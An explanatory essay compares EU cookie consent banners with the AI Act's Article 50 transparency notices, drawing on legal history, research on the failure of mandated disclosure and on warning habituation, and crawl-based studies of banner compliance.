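# What cookie consent banners teach about mandatory AI transparency notices

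## What do the cookie rules and the AI notice rules require?

A cookie consent banner is a website message asking visitors to accept or refuse cookies (small files the website stores in their browsers) and similar tracking. An AI notice is any legally required statement, label or icon that lets people know an AI system is in use, or that AI made or altered what they are seeing or hearing. Europeans have clicked on banners for about fifteen years. AI notices became a general duty in the European Union only on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply.

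The cookie rules and the AI notice rules both assume that a person who learns something at the right moment can act on it. Cookie banners are the largest online test of that idea so far, and researchers and regulators have measured the results closely, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence about AI notices. But the cookie rules require a company to ask for permission, while Article 50 only requires it to tell people something. One of Article 50's four duties produces a signal that no person sees.

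### What cookies do

The web's basic protocol treats each page request separately, so a shop's website has no built-in way to link the person opening the checkout page to the book they put in the basket a minute ago. Klonick (2025) explains in *Ban Cookie Banners* that cookies solve this problem. The site sends the browser a short string of text, perhaps containing a session number and the visitor's preferred language, and the browser returns the string with its next request.

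Only the internet domain that stored a cookie can read it. But a modern web page loads advertisements, scripts and other content from many domains, and each can store its own cookie. These third-party cookies allow tracking across more than one site. The companies behind them can then share information through a process that Tomíšek, in *Cookies and EU Law*, describes as cookie synchronisation. The browser's request for an image or script passes through several domains in turn, carrying identifiers with it, until two companies know that their separate identifiers refer to the same browser. Much of the online advertising trade relies on this exchange, which is why someone can see advertisements for the same pair of shoes across the web for a week.

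Websites use cookies to keep shopping baskets working, but third parties can also use them to build a profile of a visitor. Lawmakers could not ban cookies outright without breaking ordinary websites.

### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

The European Commission's 2000 draft of what became the ePrivacy Directive did not mention cookies. The European Parliament added a rule that at first prohibited cookies without "prior, explicit consent". Advertisers campaigned against it under the slogan "Save the cookies", and the Council, where national governments sit, replaced consent with a milder requirement. Under the directive as adopted in 2002, a site had to tell people clearly what its cookies were for and give them a chance to refuse them.

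Seven years later the EU changed the rule to require consent, though accounts of the reason differ. Tomíšek thinks the likely trigger was a scandal over Sony BMG music CDs, whose copy-protection software secretly installed itself on customers' computers. Klonick points instead to a run of mergers in online advertising, above all Google's $3.1 billion purchase of the tracking network DoubleClick. The CD scandal would explain why the Commission's 2007 proposal widened the rule to cover software that arrives without an internet connection. It is a weaker explanation for the consent requirement, which came from Parliament during the later negotiations.

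The amended Article 5(3) allows a site to store or read information on someone's device only if that person "has given his or her consent" after receiving "clear and comprehensive information". It exempts storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for, such as a cookie that remembers what is in a shopping basket. A website that does no tracking therefore doesn't need to ask for consent.

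The people who passed this text probably did not expect a pop-up on every site. Parliament's first draft of the change treated browser settings as prior consent. The Commission rejected that draft, and Parliament dropped the phrase from the article in its second reading, but a version of it remained in the directive's preamble. It says that, where technically possible and effective, a user may express consent through "the appropriate settings of a browser or other application" (The Register, 2009). Just before the final vote, thirteen member states said on record that they did not see the new wording as a change, and that consent could still take the form of a right to refuse.

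The advertising industry read the text the same way. In Research Live's *IAB Europe says nothing to fear from EU cookie rules*, the trade body IAB Europe said existing browser controls were enough, while a lawyer at Pinsent Masons called this "optimistic" because a preamble carries less weight than an article. Another objection was that most browsers accepted cookies by default and most people never changed the settings. In 2010 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection regulators that advised the Commission, rejected the industry's view. Pinsent Masons' *Cookie consent can't be implied from browser settings, say privacy watchdogs* reported its conclusion that sites needed consent in advance.

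### How the banner became the standard answer

None of these texts required a banner. In their 2010 opinion, the regulators accepted that a person could consent once to an advertising network covering thousands of websites, instead of answering each site separately.

Vague law and cautious companies together produced the banner. A directive sets a goal and leaves each EU country to write its own law, and the countries diverged. Britain at first tolerated implied consent, while the Netherlands pressed for an explicit yes. Websites serve all these countries at once, so, according to Klonick, the advertising technology industry settled on one format broad enough to satisfy the different national laws. It combined a prominent notice, an assumption that anyone who stayed on the site had agreed, some way to control unnecessary cookies, and a link to a detailed policy. Visitors saw a strip across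 the page with a link and an "OK" button.

Then the meaning of consent changed underneath it. The ePrivacy Directive has no definition of its own and borrows one from general data protection law. When the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the older law in May 2018, cookie consent took on the GDPR's standard automatically. Consent must be:

- freely given: the visitor has a real choice and can say no without suffering for it;
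- specific: a yes covers stated purposes, such as advertising or audience measurement, and does not stretch to others;
- informed: the visitor knows who wants the data and what for;
- unambiguous: the visitor does something clearly affirmative, such as clicking a button.

Under the GDPR's preamble, silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. In *Case C‑673/17* (2019), usually called Planet49, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law is final, held that a box the visitor must untick does not produce valid consent. A banner announcing that "by continuing to browse you accept cookies" was no longer defensible either. Sites had to ask visitors for consent and wait for an answer, or risk a GDPR fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

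Cookie banners spread beyond Europe because large companies found it cheaper to show one banner everywhere than to build a separate one for Europe. Many companies adapted theirs for California, where a 2018 privacy law requires a link headed "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The European Commission adopted the banner too. *Cookies and similar technologies*, its guide for its own web teams, offers a ready-made kit that puts a banner at the top of the page in 24 languages. By September 2025 the Commission was reviewing the cookie rules, partly to limit what it called "consent fatigue".

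Klonick wants banners abolished, and her history argues for that position, but it is compatible with Tomíšek's more neutral account in describing the banner as an industry convention that regulators then made firmer. The convention also gave companies considerable freedom over design, and so a temptation to use dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards a choice that serves the company. EU regulators also call these deceptive design patterns. For example, a banner may have a large, brightly coloured "Accept all" button but no button for refusing, only a small grey "Settings" link to a second screen full of switches. Refusing takes longer than accepting, so a visitor in a hurry will probably not bother.

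### Article 50 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides its notice duties between providers, which develop an AI system and market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. A firm that sells a chatbot is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a video with somebody else's AI tool is a deployer. A private person who makes AI pictures for fun is neither, even if they post the pictures on social media. The Act also covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU receive their systems' output, unless the companies could not have foreseen that use.

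Of the cookie rules, Article 50 looks most like the 2002 directive, but without the right to refuse. It requires that people be told when they are talking to a machine or when a camera is being used to infer their mood. Someone who dislikes a company's chatbot can close the window, but Article 50 does not entitle them to talk to a human instead. Because Article 50 does not require consent, companies lack the main motive for the dark patterns found in cookie banners, though they may still have reasons to keep the notice inconspicuous.

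The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) contain the fullest official interpretation of the article. They are not binding, and the CJEU may still interpret it differently.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system

Under Article 50(1), the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission takes interaction to mean a two-way exchange. Its definition covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and social media bots, but not out-of-office replies, spam filters or recommendation systems. It also excludes AI tools that help a human customer service agent phrase an answer, as long as the human is the one replying.

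On this reading, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, must disclose on whose behalf they are acting as well as that they are artificial. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will encounter people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever an encounter is reasonably likely.

The main exception applies when it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, a standard taken from consumer law, that they are interacting with an AI. According to the Commission, general awareness that chatbots exist does not show that people recognise one when they meet it, and the exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot on a shop's help page does not, because customers may think a person is replying.

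The other exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, such as an AI agent working undercover. It does not cover a police chatbot that the public uses to report offences.

Like the cookie rules, the AI notice rules specify the result but not the technique. One prominent notice before the first exchange is enough in most cases, but a line in the terms and conditions is not. The Commission is aware of the cookie precedent, since it asks providers to avoid "banner blindness", people's tendency to pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly.

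### Machine-readable marking

Article 50(2) also applies to providers, but the mark it requires is meant to be read first by software. A provider whose system generates or manipulates images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format, for instance with metadata in the file or a watermark in the image, and must make sure that people have a way to detect the mark. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

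AI output does not need a mark if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission's examples include red-eye removal, spellchecking, noise reduction and even the translation of text. A summary of a text does need a mark, as does a photograph in which the system has replaced a face. The duty does not cover source code or very short outputs such as image captions. Crime-fighting systems are exempt here too.

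In one of the Commission's examples, someone uses an AI tool to make a realistic fake picture for a family Christmas card. The tool's provider must mark the file, but the person who sends the card does not have to label the picture.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The third duty, in Article 50(3), requires deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them, whether the analysis happens on the spot or later from a recording. An emotion recognition system infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or a voice. A biometric categorisation system uses the same sort of data to sort people into groups, for example by age.

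Article 50 requires the deployer to disclose that the system is running, but not why. Data protection law often requires that explanation. The Guidelines give the examples of a pop-up before a computer game that records players' faces to capture their emotions, and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups. The duty does not apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

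The notice also does not make an unlawful AI system lawful. The AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, even when people are notified of it. Cookie banners differ in this respect, because valid consent given through a banner makes otherwise unlawful tracking lawful.

### Deepfakes and texts on matters of public interest

Article 50(4) requires deployers to put labels that people can see or hear on two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" broadly enough to include a realistic person who could plausibly exist but doesn't, though a court might disagree. On the current reading, a video of a synthetic chief executive congratulating the staff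 is a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not, because nobody would believe it.

The deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark and must add a disclosure that people can perceive without special tools. A lighter rule lets the deployer disclose in a way that does not spoil the work if the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. This rule is limited largely by the word "evidently". The ordinary rule applies to works that mix information with creativity.

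The duty also covers text that AI wrote or altered, when someone publishes it to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, public health and consumer safety. Under a wide exception, the text needs no label if a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, so a spellcheck is not enough. According to *Show your work* (2026), a commentary on the Guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper, publishers lose the exception if an AI system reworks the text after the editor has signed it off.

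A newspaper that has an editor check its AI-drafted summaries can therefore publish them without a label, but a website that posts unreviewed AI-written articles on EU policy must add one. The rule probably gives careful publishers a reason to keep a human in charge, which may do more good than the label would. But it also relies on publishers who skip the review to label their own text, and they seem less likely than careful publishers to do so. Readers cannot infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text.

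The Commission does not count social media platforms and broadcasters as deployers when they only pass on other people's content. It "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act does not allow it to require this. The largest platforms do have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to deal with risks such as AI-made disinformation.

All four duties can apply to a single product. DLA Piper imagines a financial firm whose website has a realistic AI adviser. Customers talk to it, its face and voice are synthetic, it checks their expressions for signs of stress, and it publishes market commentary that no human has properly reviewed. Each feature triggers a different duty, and the software vendor and the firm may share responsibility.

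### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law commonly known as the AI Omnibus gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market before that day until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, and that grace period is now over. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, less than a week before the original deadline. It also postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but it did not change the start date of the other notice duties.

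Companies had little time to study the official interpretation. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the Guidelines on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. Content that AI generated before 2 August does not need to be labelled retroactively, except for public-interest text published on or after that date.

The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. For EU institutions, it is EUR 750,000. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product rules, do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them. The Commission's AI Office handles a narrower set of cases, mainly those where one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it is built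 on.

### AI notice laws outside the EU

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025, earlier than the EU's rules. They combine an explicit label that people can see or hear with an implicit one in the file's metadata. They go further than the EU on distribution by requiring platforms to check uploads for the metadata and label content that appears to be synthetic. A user may ask for output without the explicit label, but the provider must then state the user's responsibility and keep a log for at least six months.

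India also places much of the work on platforms. Amendments to its Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that create realistic synthetic images, audio or video to label them prominently and, where feasible, to embed permanent metadata. Large social media companies must ask users whether the material they upload is synthetic and take technical steps to verify the answer. The labelling rules do not cover ordinary text.

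South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category. They must also label generative output and make the label on deepfakes clear enough for users to recognise. The maximum fine for failing to give notice is 30 million won, far below the EU's, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

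In the United States, the rules come from the states. California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. The legislature rescheduled it to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The act requires these services to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, supply a free detection tool, and offer users the option of a visible label. The label requirement is weaker than the EU's because the user decides whether the label appears.

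States differ on when chatbots must be disclosed. A California law passed in 2018, which took effect in July 2019, forbids undisclosed bots only where someone intends to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The state's companion chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, regardless of intent. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to give a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues, even if no one is likely to be fooled. Utah requires most businesses to disclose their use of AI only when a customer clearly asks, but members of licensed professions must disclose it unprompted in high-risk exchanges, such as those involving health or financial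 advice. New York City has a separate law on automated hiring tools.

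## How could a required notice inform people, and what could stop it?

A legal duty to give notice works only if the company shows the notice and a person then notices it, understands it and uses what they have learned. These steps make up the disclosure chain. Using a notice can mean asking for a human, checking a chatbot's medical answer with a doctor, or deciding not to believe a video.

### The disclosure chain in numbers

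Suppose the law requires a notice on an online shop's chatbot, and 1,000 people open the chat. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Share who pass it | People left | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company shows the notice | 90% | 900 | The company ignores the duty, or the notice does not load on some phones |
| The person notices it | 50% | 450 | Small type, a poor position, bad timing, too many earlier notices |
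| The person understands it | 60% | 270 | Vague wording, an unfamiliar icon, a language the person reads badly |
| The person uses it | 30% | 81 | No alternative to the AI system, too much effort, indifference |

Only 81 people, about 8% of the audience, act on the notice, although no single step looks disastrous. The rates multiply (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.081), so the final share can't exceed the lowest rate.

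Improving one step may therefore achieve little. If regulators caught every company that left the notice out, the first rate would rise to 100%, but the number of people who use the notice would only rise from 81 to 90. Plainer wording that raised understanding from 60% to 90% would bring it to about 122. The last step has the most room for improvement, but it depends on whether people care and have an alternative, which redrafting the notice can't change. Improving one step can also make another worse. A longer text might raise understanding to 80% but put off so many people that only 35% pay attention to it. Then 76 people would use the notice instead of 81.

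Whether 8% counts as failure depends on the notice's purpose. In the example, 270 people understand that they are talking to an AI and most of them carry on, perhaps because they only want to know when a parcel will arrive. Article 50(1) of the AI Act is about people knowing that they are dealing with AI, so the relevant figure there is 27%. But a label on a fake video of a politician achieves little if viewers understand it and still believe the video.

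People who misread a notice may end up worse off than if they had never seen it. Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, cites research in which most Californian adults took the mere existence of a privacy policy to mean that the company limited what it did with their data. AI labels create a similar risk for content that has no label. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, warns that people who see labels on some posts may infer that unlabelled posts are authentic. The calculation above leaves out this mistake, called implied authenticity, because it affects people looking at unlabelled content. A labelling scheme could therefore do well at all four steps and still make the public more easily fooled by AI content that it failed to label.

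### The case against mandatory disclosure

Lawyers were arguing about required notices long before anyone proposed labelling AI. The best-known attack comes from two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure requirements, and reviewed the research on whether such requirements work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

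1. Lawmakers require disclosure so that people will make better decisions about unfamiliar and complex matters, such as a mortgage or an operation.
2. In practice, people seldom read what they receive, and those who read it seldom understand or use it.
3. The failure is inherent in the method, because lawmakers, companies and readers must each do several difficult things in turn.
4. Simpler wording and more education cannot repair it.
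5. Disclosure also has costs and does harm of its own.

They conclude that lawmakers should stop requiring disclosure out of habit and look for a solution that fits each problem. They do not propose a general replacement because they doubt that any one technique could work across so many fields.

Their evidence that people don't read is hard to dispute. One software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement for any user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. In a study by Bakos and colleagues, about one online shopper in a thousand opened the standard terms before buying. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on the page, although such pages average more than 2,000 words. Understanding is little better, even when the message is short and the stakes are high. When researchers read American detainees their rights and asked them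 to paraphrase each part immediately, only 38.5% showed good comprehension of the easiest wording.

The claim that disclosure is bound to fail rests on the idea that it requires what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call an "impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". Their series is a longer version of the disclosure chain. It starts with lawmakers, who must choose the right information and describe it clearly. Companies must then interpret the rule, gather the facts and make an honest effort. But they can follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment, and many presented the incentives as a reward for good care.

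Each notice might be reasonable on its own, but together they can be too much to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he meets. He reads the warnings on his vitamins and toaster cord, 3,350 words of terms before the sports scores, and a two-page form before a flu jab. He falls asleep over his mortgage papers and doesn't get to the evening's football until the third quarter. A lawmaker who asks only whether one more piece of information would improve a particular decision overlooks all the other decisions and disclosures people face that day.

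The authors think that experts have tried for decades to make notices simpler and that the results have been disappointing, because explaining a complicated matter in easy words takes many words. One carefully simplified guide for prostate cancer patients still required a seventh-grade reading level, which the authors say excludes roughly half the population.

Required notices can also do harm. They use up attention that people could have given to more useful messages, and the fixed cost of compliance weighs more on small firms than on large ones. A notice can also protect the company. American courts may strike out an oppressive contract term if the company hid it, but a company that disclosed the term in the prescribed form can answer that it hid nothing. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the later book, argues that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed,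 and can do more harm than good."

Most of the evidence concerns long documents about complicated choices, while "You are chatting with an AI" is short and simple. The premise that simplification is hopeless therefore applies only weakly to AI notices. Accumulation is a much more serious problem, because AI notices add to all the notices people already receive, and their number will grow as more services use AI. A company may also follow a rule about AI labels as grudgingly as a rule about doctors' pay.

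### Replies to the case

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The two do discuss nutrition labels and call them relatively successful, but they doubt how much of the change in people's shopping the labels caused. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* adds that a disclosure should be judged by its aim, which may be to help people choose among the products now on sale (static) or to make companies improve those products (dynamic). The number of people who read a disclosure is a poor measure of whether companies have improved their products.

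Calo accepts most of the evidence against written notices. He and a colleague once tried to compare short and long privacy policies but could not, because nobody in either group clicked on the policy. But he thinks critics have condemned notice in general after examining only notices made of words and symbols. He proposes "visceral" notice, which informs people through the experience of using a product. For example, lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed requiring phone cameras to make a shutter sound, so that people nearby would know someone had taken a picture.

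Calo suspects that people take longer to start ignoring experiences than messages. If a city put up signs warning that electric cars are silent, pedestrians would stop reading them, but they would presumably keep avoiding cars that made an engine noise. He cites an experiment in which people paid for their coffee through an honesty box more often when a picture of eyes was nearby, and the effect was the same in week nine as in week two. He acknowledges that people may come to ignore these cues too, especially if designers use them everywhere.

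An AI voice that sounded recognisably artificial would be a visceral notice, one that nobody would need to read. But Calo also cites evidence that people respond to voices, faces and other human features in a machine as though a person were present, even when they know that there is no one. A customer may therefore read "AI assistant" at the top of the screen, understand it, and still confide in a friendly chatbot called Emma, in which case the notice would fail at the last step of the disclosure chain.

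Calo also describes benefits from notices that hardly anyone reads. A 1999 American law required financial institutions to tell customers how they shared personal data, and many had to investigate their own practices, often for the first time, to write the notices. A Californian law requires warnings about hundreds of harmful chemicals, and the manufacturers of the correction fluid Liquid Paper changed its formula in response. Regulators, journalists and campaigners can also compare a notice with what the company does. AI notices might bring some of the same benefits, since a firm must find out where it uses AI before it can say so. But a two-word label gives outsiders far less to check than a bank's description of its data sharing.

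There is also a political argument for keeping notices in privacy law. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* argues that it is imprudent to give up existing tools for better ones that may never come, because strong privacy legislation looked unlikely in the United States. The argument is weaker in the EU, which has shown that it can pass such laws.

### When disclosure fits a decision

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) compares disclosure rules that worked with ones that did not, using eight well-established and well-studied American systems. It describes an "action cycle" with six parts: a law creates the system, companies release new information, users take it in, users act on it, companies notice what users have done, and companies respond. The disclosure chain covers only the part of this cycle that ends with the user.

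They also distinguish between a disclosure having an effect and being effective. Congress required nutrition labels partly to reduce heart disease. If shoppers use the labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without serving that purpose.

On their account, people use new information only when it becomes part of the way they already make decisions. That is likely under three conditions:

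- value: the information helps people get something they want, and they have a real choice;
- compatibility: it arrives in a suitable format, at the time and place of the decision;
- comprehensibility: people can understand it without much work.

Hygiene grades in restaurant windows do well on all three, but reports of medical errors in hospitals do not. Patients often go to hospital unexpectedly, their insurance and location limit their choice, and they are used to asking their doctor or family for advice. Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because employees could not easily change jobs or working conditions.

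Companies sometimes respond to a disclosure requirement before any user does. According to Fung and colleagues, American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their emissions were published. But Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, prefer a ban to disclosure where people's differing responses would leave an unacceptable danger in place, as with mercury in food.

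This account conflicts with Ben-Shahar and Schneider less than the tone of the debate suggests. Both sides think that many steps have to succeed before a notice works, but they disagree about how often that can happen. AI notices do fairly well on compatibility, since a chatbot's notice appears when the conversation starts and a deepfake label can appear on the video itself. Comprehensibility should be achievable with a plain sentence, though it is harder with an icon. Value is the doubtful condition, because a customer who would rather talk to a person gains little from learning that there isn't one.

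Companies also differ in how easily they can see people's reactions to a notice. A shop can count the customers who leave when they learn that its adviser is a chatbot, and may hire people if enough leave. A publisher cannot easily tell whether readers trusted an article less because of its label, so it has less reason to change anything.

Even a notice that works may not help everyone equally. Fung and colleagues report research suggesting that older people, new immigrants and people with less education were less able to use nutrition labels. In *When Disclosure Works Too Well*, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler also find that effective disclosure can affect groups unevenly, sometimes in troubling ways.

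### Habituation to computer warnings

Habituation, or banner blindness, mainly affects the second step of the disclosure chain. It is easy to study in computer warnings because software can record how people respond to each one.

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog, varying three features, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button text indicated a free choice. The effect of politeness was surprising because research in social psychology had suggested that it would increase consent.

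Böhme and Köpsell attribute the result to habit. Most people had clicked through many end-user licence agreements, the long legal texts shown when installing software. The more a dialog looked like one of these, the more readily people accepted it. Polite or unusual wording made the dialog look less like a licence agreement and may have made some users stop and think. To distinguish considered answers from automatic ones, they looked at how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help.

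The experiment did not follow individuals as they became habituated, so the role of licence agreements is an inference, which the paper qualifies with "presumably". If the inference is right, habituation can spread from one kind of message to another, and people who have spent years dismissing consent banners may dismiss a similar-looking AI notice the first time they see it. Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz (2021) argue in *Stop the Consent Theater* that consent notices have already trained visitors to accept everything.

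Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to study people who saw security warnings day after day. Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it declined less when the warnings' appearance varied. In a separate field experiment with phone apps, people heeded permission warnings less as the weeks went by, and again the decline was slower when the design varied. This is a problem for AI labels, because a standard label is easier to learn but probably also easier to stop noticing.

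The largest of these studies points the other way. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, used the measurement tools built into Chrome and Firefox to record more than 25 million warnings. According to Threatpost (2013), they collected the data in May and June of that year and considered only warnings that users could bypass. The study measured how often people clicked through to the suspicious site anyway:

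- Firefox warnings about malware and phishing: about a tenth of the time;
- Chrome warnings about malware and phishing: about a quarter;
- Firefox warnings about SSL, the technology that secures a connection: about a third.

Most people heeded these warnings, contrary to what many security experts believed. But users continued past Chrome's SSL warning 70% of the time, which suggests that people heed some warnings and ignore others. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, a later study of Chrome's malware warning, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that users clicked through about a fifth of the time, and that their browsing history affected whether they heeded it.

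A warning that turns back nine people in ten does far better than the 8% in the invented example. Some of those people may have left without understanding the warning, because it replaced the page and leaving was the easy option. The browser warnings in the study also had advantages that few AI notices share. They interrupted people, concerned an immediate danger, and offered an obvious safe action. The company that wrote them had no stake in the suspicious site and wanted its users to leave.

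An AI label usually appears beside content that people have come to see, and most of that content is harmless. After scrolling past hundreds of labels on holiday pictures and advertisements, people learn that the label rarely matters. Irfan fears that they will then scroll past the one on a fake election video. The browser results show that this outcome isn't inevitable, but they don't refute the fear. A label that appeared only on realistic fakes might remain more effective than a label on everything.

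### A request for consent and an informational label

Consent banners and AI notices give companies different incentives. A consent banner often blocks part of the page and asks for a decision, and the company gains if the visitor says yes. Silence does not count as consent, so the company needs visitors to notice the banner and answer it.

Companies tend to nag visitors with consent banners because they lose money when a visitor refuses. They have a reason to ask again on the next visit, and to make agreeing the quickest way to dismiss the question. Visitors who agree are not asked again. Dark patterns in banners therefore mostly concern the choice between agreeing and refusing.

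Most AI notices don't require a response from the user. The company meets its obligation by displaying the notice properly and gains nothing from a response. It may even benefit if users don't see the notice. A customer who believes that a chatbot is a person may not ask for a human agent, whose time costs money, and a publisher may worry that readers will trust a labelled article less. For such companies, the most convenient notice is one that passes an inspection but that users overlook.

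The temptation to hide a required notice is old. Calo retells the legend that the Roman emperor Caligula published a law in tiny writing and posted it in a corner, where nobody could copy it. Irfan gives a modern case: YouTube requires creators to disclose certain altered or synthetic content, but often puts the disclosure in the expanded description, which many viewers never open. People usually see a consent banner, which fails later in the disclosure chain, but a concealed AI label fails before anyone has a chance to understand it.

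Although companies tend to conceal their use of AI, some advertise their AI features and are happy to label them. Others may label too much, because a label costs almost nothing and a missing one can lead to a fine. A cautious publisher might mark every article as "may contain AI" to avoid deciding which ones need the label. Readers would then learn little from it.

A few AI notices are more like cookie banners. New York law requires AI companions to repeat their reminders every three hours, so users may stop noticing them. But the company still gains nothing from the user's reply and has no commercial reason to make the reminder more insistent than the law requires.

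Every click on a consent banner can be recorded, so researchers could measure precisely how people respond when a button moves or changes colour. But someone who reads an AI label and carries on leaves the same record as someone who never saw it. Traffic figures are therefore less likely to reveal that a company is hiding its AI notices than that it is nagging users for consent.

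## How many consent banners follow the law?

Estimates of how many consent banners comply with EU law range from about 12% to 45%. Much of that spread comes from researchers testing different things. Some check only whether a website shows a banner. Others check whether its design gives visitors a lawful choice, for example by placing a refuse button beside the accept button. A few click "Reject" and see whether the site stops tracking. A newspaper's website that showed a banner with two equal buttons, but set advertising cookies whichever one the reader clicked, would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

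As with consent banners, we can ask whether an AI notice exists and how it is designed. But the question of whether the company respects the user's choice hardly arises, because AI notices don't offer one.

### How a crawl tests a banner

Nobody can check tens of thousands of websites by hand, so researchers use a crawl, an automated visit to many sites that records what each one shows and does. One of the fullest descriptions comes from Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*. Their crawler used German internet addresses, so that websites would treat it as a visitor in the EU, and went through roughly these steps:

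1. Load the page in a browser and detect its language.
2. Find the banner. The crawler uses a list that ad blockers rely on to hide cookie banners, and also looks for anything that sits on top of the rest of the page. It keeps an element only if it contains a sentence with the word "cookie" and a verb, which rules out a bare "Cookie policy" link.
3. Record the text and the buttons. A language model sorts the buttons into accept, reject, close, save and settings. The crawler opens the settings screens and records those as well.
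4. Click one of the buttons, visit other pages on the site, scroll to the bottom of each, and save the cookies.
5. Clear the browser and repeat with the next option. A site gets up to five runs: accept, reject, close, save the default choices, and do nothing.
6. Compare the cookies from the different runs.

Some cookies remain lawful after a visitor refuses consent, and a site may even need one to remember the refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues therefore trained software to recognise cookies used for advertising or analytics (measuring how people use a site), rather than counting all cookies. They treated a site as tracking only if it set at least two of these, so that one misclassified cookie would not count against it. The results are still only potential violations, because automated detection makes mistakes and no court has examined the individual sites.

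### Minimum conditions for a lawful design

In September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, crawled the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. They looked for banners from the five most common consent management platforms, which are companies that supply ready-made banners to many websites, and managed to record 680. A banner passed if it met three conditions:

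- the visitor had to do something clear to consent, such as clicking a button;
- refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything;
- no optional purpose or advertising company was ticked in advance.

Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, met all three requirements. About a third treated something other than a clear yes as consent, most often just visiting the site. More than half had pre-ticked boxes, and half had no button to refuse all cookies. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used a banner from Quantcast.

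These were minimum conditions. Nouwens and colleagues ignored the colour and size of the buttons and did not judge the quality of the information, so at most 11.8% of the sites they studied followed the law. The amount of information was often unmanageable. Among sites that listed the companies receiving data, the median list had 315 names. Where sites described these companies, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, which would take half an hour to read.

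The crawler recorded what the banners displayed but not what the websites did next. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) examined part of this next step on European websites that used the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard run by the trade body IAB Europe. Under this framework, the banner stores the visitor's answer as a coded record that advertising companies can read. The researchers compared this record with what the visitor had done.

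Later papers report this study's figures differently. Nouwens and colleagues say that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything, and 7.7% ignored the visitor's choice. Bouhoula and colleagues give 10% and 5%, possibly because they used a later version of the study. On either set of figures, sites seem to ignore refusals only rarely.

### What happens after a refusal

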